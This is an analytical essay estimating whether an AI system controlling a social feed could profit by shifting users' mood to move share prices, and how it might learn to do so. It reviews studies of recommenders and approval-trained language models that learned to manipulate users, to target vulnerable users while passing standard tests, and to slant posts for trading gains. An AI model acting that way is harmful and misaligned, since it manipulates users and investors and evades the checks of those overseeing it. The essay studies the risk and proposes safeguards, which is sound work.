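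| Day-to-day variation in positive words (percentage points) | Size of a 0.1-point shift (day-to-day standard deviations) | Change in share prices (basis points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 |

These answers are 10 to 50 times larger than the mistaken one, and they apply whether the feed becomes gloomier or more cheerful.

### How much word use varies between days

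Twitter data give some support to the largest variation in the table. For *Tracking collective emotions in 16 countries during COVID-19*, Chauhan, Belhekar and colleagues (2024) counted positive words in more than 10 million posts from early 2020. The day-to-day standard deviation was 0.47 points in South Africa and 0.42 in Venezuela. But all the posts were about the pandemic, and the share of positive words jumped in every country in mid-March. Facebook updates about everything from birthdays to football should vary less from day to day.

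Karabulut's paper suggests a smaller figure, though only indirectly. Under the published formula, which divides by the day-to-day standard deviation, the index's positive component should have a standard deviation of 1. In Karabulut's summary table, the standard deviation is 0.023, or 0.014 after adjusting for weekday, month and recent trend. Facebook may have instead divided by the much larger spread between individual users or updates.

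If that guess is right, we can use the experiment to convert the figure into points of word use. A shift of 0.1 points was 0.02 of an individual standard deviation, so one individual standard deviation is about 5 points. The day-to-day variation would then be 0.014 × 5, or 0.07 points. But the experiment measured each person's words over a week, and single updates vary more than weekly totals, so the true figure could easily be twice as large. A variation of 0.1 or 0.2 points therefore seems more likely than 0.5.

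The index also subtracts one standardised number from another, so its standard deviation need not be 1 even if Facebook followed the formula exactly. If positive and negative words vary independently, the standard deviation is √2, or about 1.4. A day that scores 2 on the index would then be about 1.4 standard deviations happier than average. Using positive words alone avoids this problem, and Karabulut's estimate for them is almost the same, at 11.46 basis points.

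Karabulut also subtracted the average of the previous 20 trading days, so the estimate applies only to a recent change in mood. If a platform made its feed more cheerful and left it that way, the new level would become the baseline within a month. To keep earning, a system would have to let the mood fall back and lift it again, or alternate between cheering people up and depressing them.

### Who the feed reaches

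The 0.1-point shift applies only to people whose feeds change. When Karabulut wrote, about half of Americans used Facebook, and slightly more than half of those users logged on in a given day. About 12 per cent of users were 55 or older, compared with 26 per cent of the population, and older people tend to own more shares. The effect on prices depends on how much of the market the people reached own, which could be well below their share of the population.

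An altered feed could also raise the index without having the effect on prices that a naturally happy day has. A sunny public holiday cheers up people who never use Facebook, including some who manage pension funds. A change to the feed would show up just as clearly in the index but would not affect those people's moods.

### Discounts for causation, fading and publication bias

The 11.23 figure is a correlation. Excluding overnight price changes roughly halved Karabulut's estimate, so evening news could explain about half of it.

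The feed may also have changed users' words without changing their moods. In that case, the calculation combines two measurements of vocabulary, with no change in mood connecting them.

Rain provides a rough check. Coviello and colleagues found that a rainy day reduced positive posts by 1.19 per cent, while the Facebook experiment reduced positive words by nearly 3 per cent of their usual level. A rainy day therefore has about two fifths of the experiment's effect. If changes in positive words reflected moods that moved prices, rain across the whole country should lower share prices by 1 to 5 basis points. Hirshleifer and Shumway found that rain made no difference to returns once they accounted for sunshine. But they measured the weather only in the city of each country's main exchange, and an effect of 1 or 2 basis points would be very hard to detect, so this is only weak evidence against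 the link.

The relationship may also have weakened, as the one for music did after 2020. Weiberg and Heldmann's coefficient fell by 60 per cent, while the effect of a typical mood swing fell by less. The 60 per cent figure is the relevant one here because a feed shifts mood by a fixed amount, which equals fewer standard deviations when mood varies more by itself.

The estimates need a further discount for publication bias. Correcting for this bias cut the estimate for an ordinary football defeat to about a quarter of its original size. The Facebook estimate, which only just reached statistical significance, is probably too high as well.

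These discounts overlap. An effect can seem to fade because the first study overstated it, in which case discounting for both fading and publication bias counts the same problem twice. For a middle case, it seems reasonable to keep half of the estimate after allowing for causation, two fifths of that after fading, and half of the remainder after publication bias, which leaves a tenth of the original estimate.

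### Low, middle and high cases

The discounts are judgements, and so are several of the other inputs:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in positive words per person reached (percentage points) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Share of people reached | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Day-to-day variation in positive words (percentage points) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Shift in day-to-day standard deviations | 0.025 | 0.25 | 1.5 |
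| Return before discounts (basis points) | 0.28 | 2.8 | 17 |
| Share kept after allowing for causation | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| Share kept after allowing for fading | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Share kept after allowing for publication bias | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| Return after discounts (basis points) | 0.003 | 0.28 | 8.4 |
| Gain on $1 billion before trading costs | $280 | $28,000 | $840,000 |

One basis point on $1 billion is $100,000, so the middle case is worth $28,000. The market's return on an ordinary day has a standard deviation of about 100 basis points, or $10 million on the same position.

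The high case is 3,000 times the low one because errors multiply along with the effects. If six inputs are each too high by a factor of two, the product is too high by a factor of 64. The low case could also be zero, since zero is plausible for both the effect of feeds on mood and the effect of mood on prices.

The high case assumes a surprisingly large change in national mood, 1.5 standard deviations. According to an earlier draft by Karabulut, the index was lowest on the day after Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, at −0.058, or nearly three standard deviations below average. Adjusting the feed would therefore have to move the public's mood about half as far as one of the worst days of the financial crisis did.

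Feeds might conceivably shift mood even more than this. The top of the range for feeds was 0.1 of an individual standard deviation, or about 0.5 points of positive words. With the high case's other inputs, that would be nearly four day-to-day standard deviations, well beyond the Lehman low. The formula assumes that doubling the shift doubles the return, but there is little reason to trust this so far outside the range Karabulut studied.

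### Trading costs and the system's own effect on prices

Buying and selling shares costs money even if the trades don't move the price, because sellers ask slightly more than buyers offer and brokers charge fees. These costs could have wiped out the profit from Tetlock's newspaper strategy, and the middle case is worth only about a fifteenth of what that strategy earned in a day.

A large trader also moves the price against itself. *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* (2026) describes a pattern that researchers have found in markets for shares, futures and options, in which the effect of an order on the price grows with the square root of its size. In its usual form, the law is roughly:

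price impact = σ√(Q/V)

Q is the size of the order, V is the value of all trading that day, and σ is the standard deviation of the day's return. An order four times as large moves the price twice as far. Suppose traders exchange $500 billion of shares and index futures in a day and σ is 100 basis points. Buying $1 billion then raises the price by 100 × √(1/500), or about 4.5 basis points.

The buyer pays an average of 3 basis points, two thirds of the full 4.5, because the first purchases happen before the price has moved much. If the price impact fades before the system sells, the sale costs another 3. Fees and the gap between buying and selling prices add 1 basis point, for a total of about 7.

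In the high case, the system would gain 8.4 basis points and pay 7 in trading costs, leaving a profit of $140,000 on its $1 billion trade. In the middle case, it would gain 0.28 basis points and pay the same costs, for a loss of about $670,000. A smaller trade would have less price impact, but the middle-case gain wouldn't cover even the assumed 1 basis point for fees and the price gap, so the system would lose money at any size.

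The square-root law also limits how much the high case could earn. If Q is in billions of dollars, the profit is proportional to:

Q × (8.4 − 1 − 6√Q)

This is largest when Q is about 0.7, so the best trade is around $700 million and earns about $170,000. If the price instead stayed up after the system bought, it would recover part of its costs when it sold. The price impact would then cost about a quarter as much, and the best trade would be about $11 billion and earn $2.7 million. The high case is therefore worth between $170,000 and $2.7 million each time.

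A system's maximum profit is proportional to the cube of its gain per dollar after fees. Halving that gain makes the most profitable trade a quarter as large and cuts the maximum profit to an eighth. A small error in the estimated effect of mood therefore changes the profit estimate substantially.

The effect is larger for small companies' shares, but trading them costs more. Karabulut's earlier draft found a stronger relationship for small companies, and also when markets were in turmoil. But *The Inelastic Market Hypothesis* (Bouchaud, 2021) calculates that purchases push up a share's price more when the share is volatile and when investors trade only a small fraction of the company's value each day. Both conditions are common among small companies' shares.

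### The time available to sell

The system has to buy before prices respond and sell before they fall back. Half of the Facebook effect appeared overnight, so to capture all of it, the system would have to hold shares overnight and risk bad news.

It might then have about a week to sell. After a day one standard deviation happier than usual, Karabulut's estimates for the next five trading days were +11.2, −0.4, +6.5, −0.2 and +2.3 basis points. Only the first was significant at the 5 per cent level, but there is no sign of a reversal within that week. In the separate weekly analysis, the reversal came in the second week (27 basis points) and the third (35), so someone who waited that long would have lost the whole gain and perhaps more.

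The reversal could also come much sooner. Prices began to recover on the second trading day after football defeats, and they may now correct within hours. A system would have to work out the current timing itself, and selling a day late could cost more than the entire gain in the middle case.

### Profiting from volume or volatility

A broker could earn something without betting on prices, because people may trade more when their mood is unusual. Karabulut found that trading volume rose by roughly 5 per cent for each standard deviation of the index's distance from normal, whether the day was unusually happy or gloomy. Siganos and colleagues also found more trading, and more volatile prices, when sentiment was negative.

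Suppose a broker takes $10 million a day in commissions. A 5 per cent increase is worth $500,000. The middle case's shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, again discounted to a tenth, would bring in about $12,000. This is less than the middle case earns on $1 billion before costs, but the broker would have no position to close and no price impact to pay for.

A trader might instead try to provoke strong moods and buy options that pay off when prices swing sharply in either direction. But in the music data, the link between strong moods and volatile prices disappeared after 2020.

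### How much money would have to move

We can also check whether these estimates imply a plausible flow of money into shares. *In Search of the Origins of Financial Fluctuations* (Gabaix and Koijen, 2021) estimates that moving $1 from bonds into shares raises the total value of the American stock market by about $5, with a range of $3 to $8. Most economic models predict an effect about 100 times smaller.

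Their explanation is that many large investors follow fixed rules. In a simple example, one fund owns every share in the market and must keep 80 per cent of its money in shares. It has $80 of shares and $20 of bonds. A saver moves $1 of bonds into the fund, which tries to spend 80 cents of it on shares, but nobody else has any to sell. The fund now holds $21 of bonds, so it returns to its 80 per cent target only when its shares are worth $84. The attempt to buy 80 cents' worth of shares has raised the value of the market by $4, or $5 for every dollar the fund tried to spend.

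Real markets include investors who are willing to sell when prices rise. But hedge funds, which we might expect to do this, own less than 5 per cent of the market, according to Gabaix and Koijen.

To measure the effect, they looked for occasions when a large institution or group of investors bought or sold for its own reasons, then examined what happened to prices. These private reasons are hard to separate from news that affects everyone. *Granular Instrumental Variables* (2026) argues that a later version of their method can fail to separate the two if researchers don't know in advance how strongly each investor reacts to common news. The equations then have many solutions, and the wrong ones can leave common news in trades that should be independent of it. With ten groups of investors and three common influences, there can be 36 solutions.

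Other estimates differ a lot. Bouchaud derives a multiplier of around 1 from how orders move prices. *Heterogeneity-robust granular instruments* (2023) uses the same data as Gabaix and Koijen but lets investors differ in how they respond to prices, and its estimate implies a multiplier of about 20.

With a multiplier of 5, the money that has to move is a fifth of the change in the market's value. For a market worth $50 trillion and 50 million affected investors, the amounts are:

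| | Change in share prices (basis points) | Money moving into shares | Average per investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle case | 0.28 | $280 million | $5.60 |
| High case | 8.4 | $8.4 billion | $168 |
| Facebook correlation without discounts | 11.23 | $11.2 billion | $225 |

The middle case would require only one investor in a thousand to move an extra $5,600 into shares while the rest did nothing. The high case would require 3 per cent of investors to make the same move on the same day, because of a change in their feeds that most of them wouldn't notice.

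Gabaix and Koijen report that the average pair of investor groups trades shares worth about 0.6 per cent of the market each quarter, or roughly 1 basis point of the market's value per trading day. The high case requires a flow of 1.7 basis points in a day, which is a lot to expect from a small change in mood. It isn't impossible, because purchases and sales partly cancel out over a quarter, so the flow on a single day can be well above the average.

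The multiplier therefore makes the middle case believable but doesn't confirm it. If the older models were right and prices moved one-hundredth as much, even the middle case would require $28 billion, or $560 from each affected investor. If the multiplier is 20, it would require only $1.40 from each.

Such a flow could move prices temporarily. *Extensions to the Wealth Tax Neutrality Framework* describes a 2007 study by Coval and Stafford, in which share prices fell when mutual funds sold because their investors were withdrawing money, and later recovered. Gabaix and Koijen find longer-lasting effects, but they mostly consider money that stays in the market. Investors whose good mood has passed may take their money out again.

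The multiplier also applies to the system's own purchases. Buying $1 billion of shares would raise a $50 trillion market by 1 basis point, more than three times the effect of the mood shift in the middle case.

### Owning a platform and buying reach

A platform's owner can change what people see without paying anyone, but may lose revenue by doing so. In the experiment by Kramer and colleagues, people wrote 0.3 per cent fewer words when Facebook hid negative posts and 3.3 per cent fewer when it hid positive ones. If a platform earns $100 million a day in one country and its revenue falls by the same percentages, cheering users up costs $300,000 a day and making them gloomy costs $3.3 million. In the high case, each trade makes between $170,000 and $2.7 million, so cheering users up might be profitable but making them gloomy would not.

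Revenue may not follow the number of words users write, because advertisers pay for people to read and watch. But even a 0.1 per cent fall in revenue would cost $100,000 a day, more than the $28,000 that $1 billion would earn in the middle case before trading costs.

An outsider has to buy the same influence through advertising, which is expensive because an advertiser can add posts but can't hide them. Hiding half of the positive posts reduced their share of the feed from 47 to about 31 per cent. If someone sees 100 posts a day, an advertiser would have to add about 50 more without positive words to reduce the share by the same amount. For 100 million people, that is 5 billion views a day, which would cost $25 million a day at an assumed price of $5 per thousand views.

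In the high case, the outsider would break even at a price of 3 to 54 cents per thousand views. If a tenth of the viewers owned nearly all the shares, aiming only at those investors would raise the break-even price to between 34 cents and $5.40. Users might recognise the extra posts as advertising, which could weaken the posts' effect.

The strategy is most valuable to someone who has to trade anyway. Suppose a government is selling $10 billion of shares in a state-owned bank and can choose the day. It already owns the shares, and it would pay the costs of the sale whatever the public's mood. If the bank's shares rise as much as the market, selling on a day when a friendly platform has cheered people up would bring in an extra $280,000 in the middle case and $8.4 million in the high case.

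## Whether an optimizing system would find this strategy and prefer it

The profit estimates so far are for a system that has already learned how a more cheerful feed affects share prices. A system might learn this without anyone suggesting it. Programs that learn by trial and error sometimes learn to influence people because doing so raises their score. Whether a program would learn to influence mood for profit depends on how soon it could measure the results, and on what else it could do with the same feed.

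### How a program learns to change its users

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) coined the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for a change that a learning system causes in the people or data it is judged on. Suppose a news site judges its recommendation program by how often it correctly predicts which article a reader will click. The program can raise its score by understanding readers better, but also by narrowing their interests or driving away the readers who are hardest to predict.

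A program credited only for the immediate result of each choice should have no reason to shift people's mood, because the benefit comes later. Krueger and colleagues tested this protection with a simple game. In each round a program either cooperates, which lowers its current score by half a point and raises its score in the next round by one point, or defects, which changes neither. Showing people cheerful posts today to sell shares tomorrow has the same structure as cooperating. They trained the program to maximise only its current score, so it should always have defected.

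Ordinary training almost always worked as intended. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program at once and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. With large populations, the programs often learned to cooperate, although their goal had not changed. Programs that had cooperated in the previous round scored higher in the current one, so the selection step kept them.

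The same thing happened in a simulated news service, where each article increased readers' interest in its topic and readers who disliked the top article became less likely to return. Over 20 runs, population-based training made the predictions more accurate and changed readers' interests faster and by more. Krueger and colleagues had built these influences into the simulation, so the results don't show how large they are on a real site. They also tried moving each program between copies of its environment, so that a different program received the later benefits. This removed most of the unwanted behaviour in the game but did not work well in the news service.

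Many recommendation systems are now designed to increase long-term engagement. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared a program that maximised immediate engagement with one that planned ahead. The simulated users gradually came to prefer what they expected to see. Users with certain tastes also chose more predictably, which made them easier to engage.

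The program that planned ahead moved users towards those tastes and got a total engagement of 7.49 per user, against 5.71 for the other program. But the content it showed them was worth −0.08 by their original tastes, against 1.99 for the other program's content. Adding a penalty for shifting people's tastes reduced engagement to 5.28 and raised the value by their original tastes to 6.21. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting that would give the planning program an incentive to manipulate users, and they note that real settings may not always do so.

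These experiments concern interests and tastes. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) points out that researchers sometimes use "preferences" to include mood. If a mood makes people easier to engage, the same reasoning applies, and a feed that maximises engagement could shift mood as a side effect, with no connection to a trading account. This seems more likely than the strategy examined here, because platforms measure engagement within seconds and few judge a feed by trading profits.

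### Language models trained on approval

A chatbot can affect how people feel after a conversation, and developers can train it on users' reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models to earn approval from simulated users. The models behaved safely at first, but within a few rounds of training they learned to encourage drug use and violence in therapy-like conversations when users responded well to this.

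When only 2 per cent of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, the models learned to recognise those users and behaved normally with everyone else. They scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. A trading system might likewise learn to alter only investors' feeds, which would cost less and attract less notice than altering everyone's.

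But these rewards came within one or two turns of conversation. When Williams and colleagues rewarded the models over as many as ten turns, training became too unstable to produce more harmful behaviour. A mood strategy needs a longer chain than this, in which a post changes how people feel, their feelings change how they trade, and their trades move a price.

Something similar happened with real users in April 2025, when an update to ChatGPT made it flatter people, fuel their anger and reinforce their negative emotions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and it believes this probably contributed. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. Users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like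 it, and some expert testers had only a vague sense that something was off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

This is the best evidence that training can accidentally change a system's emotional effect on a huge number of people. It is less clear how much of the change came from the ratings, since OpenAI had altered several things at once. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly notes that earlier research found more flattery after training on human preferences but did not cleanly separate the possible causes. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of developing a commercial chatbot, describes one likely mechanism. Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common, so a program trained on those ratings can learn to associate flattery with satisfaction even when flattery didn't cause it. The developers stopped using the ratings as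 a direct training target.

Training on approval can also make a model less truthful, but doesn't always. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two models to write social media posts that simulated readers would prefer. The share of posts containing disinformation rose from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent with one model and training method, but fell from 7.8 to 5.5 per cent with the other model.

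### A trading program that sets the tone of posts

Byrd's simulation comes closest to the whole strategy, because one program both traded shares and influenced what another trader read. The simulation replayed real orders from five trading days for the shares of eight large companies and a fund that tracks the S&P 500. About every 30 seconds, the trading program chose how many shares to buy or sell and a number from −1 to 1. A language model turned that number into a post about the share, ranging from extremely negative to extremely positive.

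The posts went into a feed of other artificial posts. A second program read a random sample of the feed about once a minute, classified each post as positive, neutral or negative, and traded in the direction of the prevailing tone. The first program's only goal was to increase the value of its portfolio, and it was given no description of what its two outputs did.

Byrd ran 180 trials with the posts and 180 without them. The averages across the nine securities were:

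| | Without posts | With posts |
|---|---|---|
| Trading program's profit per trial | $533 | $803 |
| Tone-reading program's result per trial | −$17 | −$20 |

The trading program's profit was therefore about 50 per cent higher with posts. It rose for seven of the nine securities and fell for Google's parent company and the software company Palantir.

Profits varied widely between trials, with a standard deviation of $1,300 to $2,700 for most of the securities. If we treat all the trials as independent, the $270 difference has a standard error of nearly $200, so it could easily be due to chance. Both sets of trials used the same five days, so comparing them day by day might give a more precise answer, but five days is a very small sample.

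The tone-reading program's losses grew by less than $3 per trial, so the trading program's extra $270 can't have come directly from it. The tone-reading program's trades may have moved prices in the trading program's favor, allowing it to profit at the expense of the replayed orders. But those orders came from a recording, and real traders would have changed theirs as the price moved.

Byrd also measured these profits on the same hour of data that the program had trained on. In a separate test without posts or a second trader, the program averaged over $500 in profit on its training hour but only about $20 on a half-hour period later the same day. Much of what it learned was evidently specific to its training data.

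The target was also unusually easy to manipulate, because it always traded on tone and never learned from its losses. Byrd suggests replacing it with a program that can learn, which might start to ignore the feed once the posts became unreliable. The experiment changed nobody's mood, but it gives some reason to think that a trading program could discover the value of slanted posts when it can set their tone directly and the reader reacts within a minute. People's moods would give it a much weaker and slower signal.

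### How long trial and error would take

Suppose a system makes its feed more cheerful on a random half of trading days and compares share returns on those days with returns on the others. Choosing the days at random removes the problems of reverse causation and shared news that affect most research on mood and markets, leaving noise as the remaining problem.

After n days, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 2σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of daily returns. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5 per cent threshold, the effect must be about 2.8 times the standard error. Solving for n gives:

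days = 31 × (σ ÷ effect)²

With a σ of 100 basis points and 250 trading days a year, the system would need:

| Effect on prices (basis points) | Trading days | Years |
|---|---|---|
| 11 (the Facebook correlation without discounts) | 2,600 | 10 |
| 8.4 (the high case) | 4,400 | 18 |
| 1 | 314,000 | 1,250 |
| 0.28 (the middle case) | 4 million | 16,000 |

An effect half as large would take four times as long to detect. The relationship between mood and prices would also have to stay the same throughout that time, but the one for music weakened by more than half within a few years.

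A program can favour whatever has worked best so far without waiting for statistical proof. After one year, it would correctly identify the direction of an 11-point effect about 81 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for a 1-point effect, which is hardly better than chance.

The program would also be testing other strategies. If it tried 1,000 worthless ones for a year, about 25 would appear by chance to earn more than 25 basis points a day. Each would look over twice as good as a real 11-point effect, so the program would probably pursue some of those instead.

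*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo, 2026) found that noise can hide even a much more direct strategy. In its simulated market, a trader could profit from the way its own orders moved the price. A program learned to do this by trial and error when volatility was moderate, even with little training data. When volatility was high, neither that program nor a conventional method found the opportunity, although it still existed. A program's own orders affect prices immediately, and the orders are known exactly. If noise can hide their effect, it can also hide the effect on prices of slightly improving readers' mood.

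### Faster ways to find the effect

Daily returns from one country are a poor way to run the experiment. If the effect appeared within a known hour, the system could ignore price movements during the rest of the day. An American trading day lasts six and a half hours, so this would cut the time needed to detect an 11-point effect from 2,600 days to about 400.

A global platform could also run the experiment in many markets at once. Suppose it has users in 40 countries and sets each country's feed at random every day. It can then compare countries on the same day, which removes the movements they share. If shared movements make up half of the variance, detecting an 11-point effect takes about 32 days, and a 1-point effect about 16 years. Measuring a single hour in every country would reduce the 16 years to about two and a half, but the middle-case effect would still take about 31 years.

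Studying the links of the chain separately would be faster still. The formula also works for people, with σ as the spread between individuals. To detect a shift of 0.02 individual standard deviations, a platform needs about 78,000 users, so one with 50 million could learn within days how its feed affects users' words. If it could also see their brokerage accounts, it could test whether those users buy more shares. Only the last link, from purchases to prices, would require market data, and the system could take that estimate from published research.

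Companies already build models of how users react. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a language model trained on records that originally covered 2.5 million users and 636 million reactions to posts. The model uses a person's history to predict whether they will like, share or comment on a new item. Developers can then train a recommendation program on simulated users instead of real ones.

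Two other studies suggest that this kind of practice can carry over. When Carroll and colleagues trained their planning program on a model learned from past data, it achieved an engagement of 6.40 with the simulation's actual users, compared with 7.49 when it was trained on them directly and 5.71 for the short-sighted program. In El and Zou's study, real people preferred sales pitches from a model trained on simulated customers to the original model's in 56 per cent of 925 comparisons. But neither result involves mood or share trading, and errors in a simulation could easily be larger than an effect of a few basis points.

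A capable language model could propose the strategy in minutes by reading the research on mood and markets, without running experiments. The same research would also give it reasons to reject the strategy. Published effects often fail to replicate, and in the middle case trading costs exceed the gain. A system that planned carefully would pursue the strategy only if it had private evidence of a larger effect or already had to trade for another reason.

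### False news and other uses of a feed

A system that can influence what millions of people read has other ways to make money. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) describes how a fake press release in 2000 cut the market value of Emulex, a technology company, by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. In 2013 a false report from the Associated Press's Twitter account cut the value of shares by $136 billion within minutes. The middle-case mood shift would change the value of a $50 trillion market by $1.4 billion, about a hundredth of the 2013 loss.

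These effects are also far easier to learn because they are so large. A movement of 700 basis points, like the one after the false tariff report, stands out on the day it happens. A program exploring at random would therefore discover the value of false news long before the value of a good mood.

When a hoax spreads, the company or agency denies it, prices recover, and investigators have a false statement to trace. Cheerful posts give no one a claim to deny, so a system might prefer the mood strategy if its objective heavily penalised false statements but not changes to a feed. However, avoiding punishment would not make up for the trading costs.

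The platform could also use its data to predict prices instead of trying to move them. Public mood varies by one standard deviation on its own, four times the shift in the middle case. If mood predicts returns, the platform could measure it every evening and trade on the result. It would lose no readers by doing this, and its trading program could learn from past records without running an experiment. Trading on private data might raise its own legal questions, but it has a clear financial advantage over altering the feed.

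### Market-abuse law and the chance of detection

American law has treated pump-and-dump schemes as securities fraud since at least 1934, as Byrd notes. In such a scheme, someone who owns a share makes false or exaggerated claims about it and then sells it once the price rises. But every post in a feed designed to cheer people up could be true, come from a real friend and have nothing to do with investing.

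Whether selecting true posts counts as manipulation probably depends on their subject and the jurisdiction. The main American anti-fraud rule covers half-truths, which are statements that mislead by what they leave out. In 2024 the Supreme Court decided that silence alone does not break that part of the rule. A platform that showed people only the good news about a company while selling its shares would be fairly close to telling a half-truth. Showing them more holiday photographs would be much further from it, although the rule also bans fraudulent schemes more generally.

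The European Union and Britain define market manipulation more broadly. Their rules cover any behaviour that is likely to affect a price and involves deception or contrivance, and they generally do not require proof of intent. A secret change to a feed, timed to suit the owner's trades, could well qualify. The EU's AI Act also bans some manipulative techniques, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, which would be hard to show for a tiny change in mood. Such a case would be new, and a court could decide it either way.

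Blaming the program would not help the firm much. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a 2026 survey of AI trading agents by Ren, Zhang and colleagues, reports that the EU's markets regulator holds firms fully responsible even for algorithms they get from other companies. However, the newest American guidance on managing the risks of banks' models does not cover AI agents.

Regulators could hardly detect the strategy from prices, because they would face the same noise as the system without knowing on which days it had altered the feed. The firm's internal records would reveal far more. If the direction of the firm's trades were unrelated to the tone of its feed, the chance of the two matching 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. An investigator with records of both could therefore find the pattern within weeks.

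Such records may not exist, or nobody may compare them. Ren and colleagues point out that official order records show what a trading agent bought but not why, and they found no study that recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision. A simple precaution is to keep trading profits out of the objective of any system that ranks posts. Separate teams and programs would make an accidental discovery of the strategy much less likely, although a firm could still use it deliberately.

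### What changes when AI agents do the trading

AI agents already trade for ordinary investors. The brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts of this kind by September 2026, according to Wang and Saxena. As agents make more of the decisions, human investors' moods should matter less. People will still decide how much money to give their agents and when to withdraw it, so mood could keep affecting prices through those choices.

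Text will probably matter more. Wang and Saxena gave a fake headline to three current language models that each held shares in a company, and all three sold everything. The researchers then put hundreds of agents that decided in the same way into a simulated market. With 400 agents, the headline caused a crash in every run. When each agent traded on its own schedule, which is more realistic, the market crashed in only 13 per cent of runs with 400 agents, but in 97 per cent with 600.

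Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which a rival shifted agents' pricing by changing how market data was presented, without altering any of the numbers. In another, 69 per cent of the fake news items given to a trading agent reached its decision, and 27 per cent changed the trade.

A feed could be useful to a manipulator even if it has no effect on anyone's feelings. If users merely copy the tone of the posts they see, trading programs that use the tone of public posts as a signal would still react.

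The effect could still be small. Many programs read posts about particular companies and would ignore ones about birthdays. Programs that learn could also stop using a signal that had become unreliable. Anyone who wanted to influence the programs would have little reason to do it by changing the feelings of millions of people, because posts or headlines written for the programs would work faster.

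### Systems that learn to profit from stress

A system might also profit by making a bad day in the markets worse. In his speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), Jonathan Hall, then an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, imagined "Flo", a trading program that learns to predict how other traders will behave. Flo might learn that it earns most when markets are unstable, and so learn to amplify any shock. This tendency could stay hidden on normal days and appear only in a crisis.

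Hall was giving his own views and said he had seen nothing like this in current markets. Wang and Saxena report that the Bank of England later warned publicly, in mid-2026, that autonomous AI agents could trigger a market meltdown.

Shifting mood might be more valuable in a crisis, since the tone of newspaper columns affected returns most in recessions. A system that had bet on falling prices could gain more from a gloomier feed during a crisis than on a quiet day.

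But a program would find this harder to learn by experiment, because prices also swing more in a crisis. If σ doubles to 200 basis points, detecting the 12-basis-point effect that García found in recessions would take about 8,700 days, and no crisis lasts that long. A program would more easily learn to amplify a shock through its own trades. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, 400 agents that sold when prices fell turned a 9 per cent drop into a 17 per cent one, without trying to influence people.

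Hall recommends strict loss limits, a manual off switch, and stress tests for hidden tendencies to amplify shocks. Wang and Saxena found that automatic halts and loss limits outside the language model removed almost all of the extra fall in their simulation. A firm whose system controlled both a feed and a trading account could extend the stress tests to the feed by simulating a market crash, giving the system a position that gains from further falls, and checking whether the posts it selects become gloomier.
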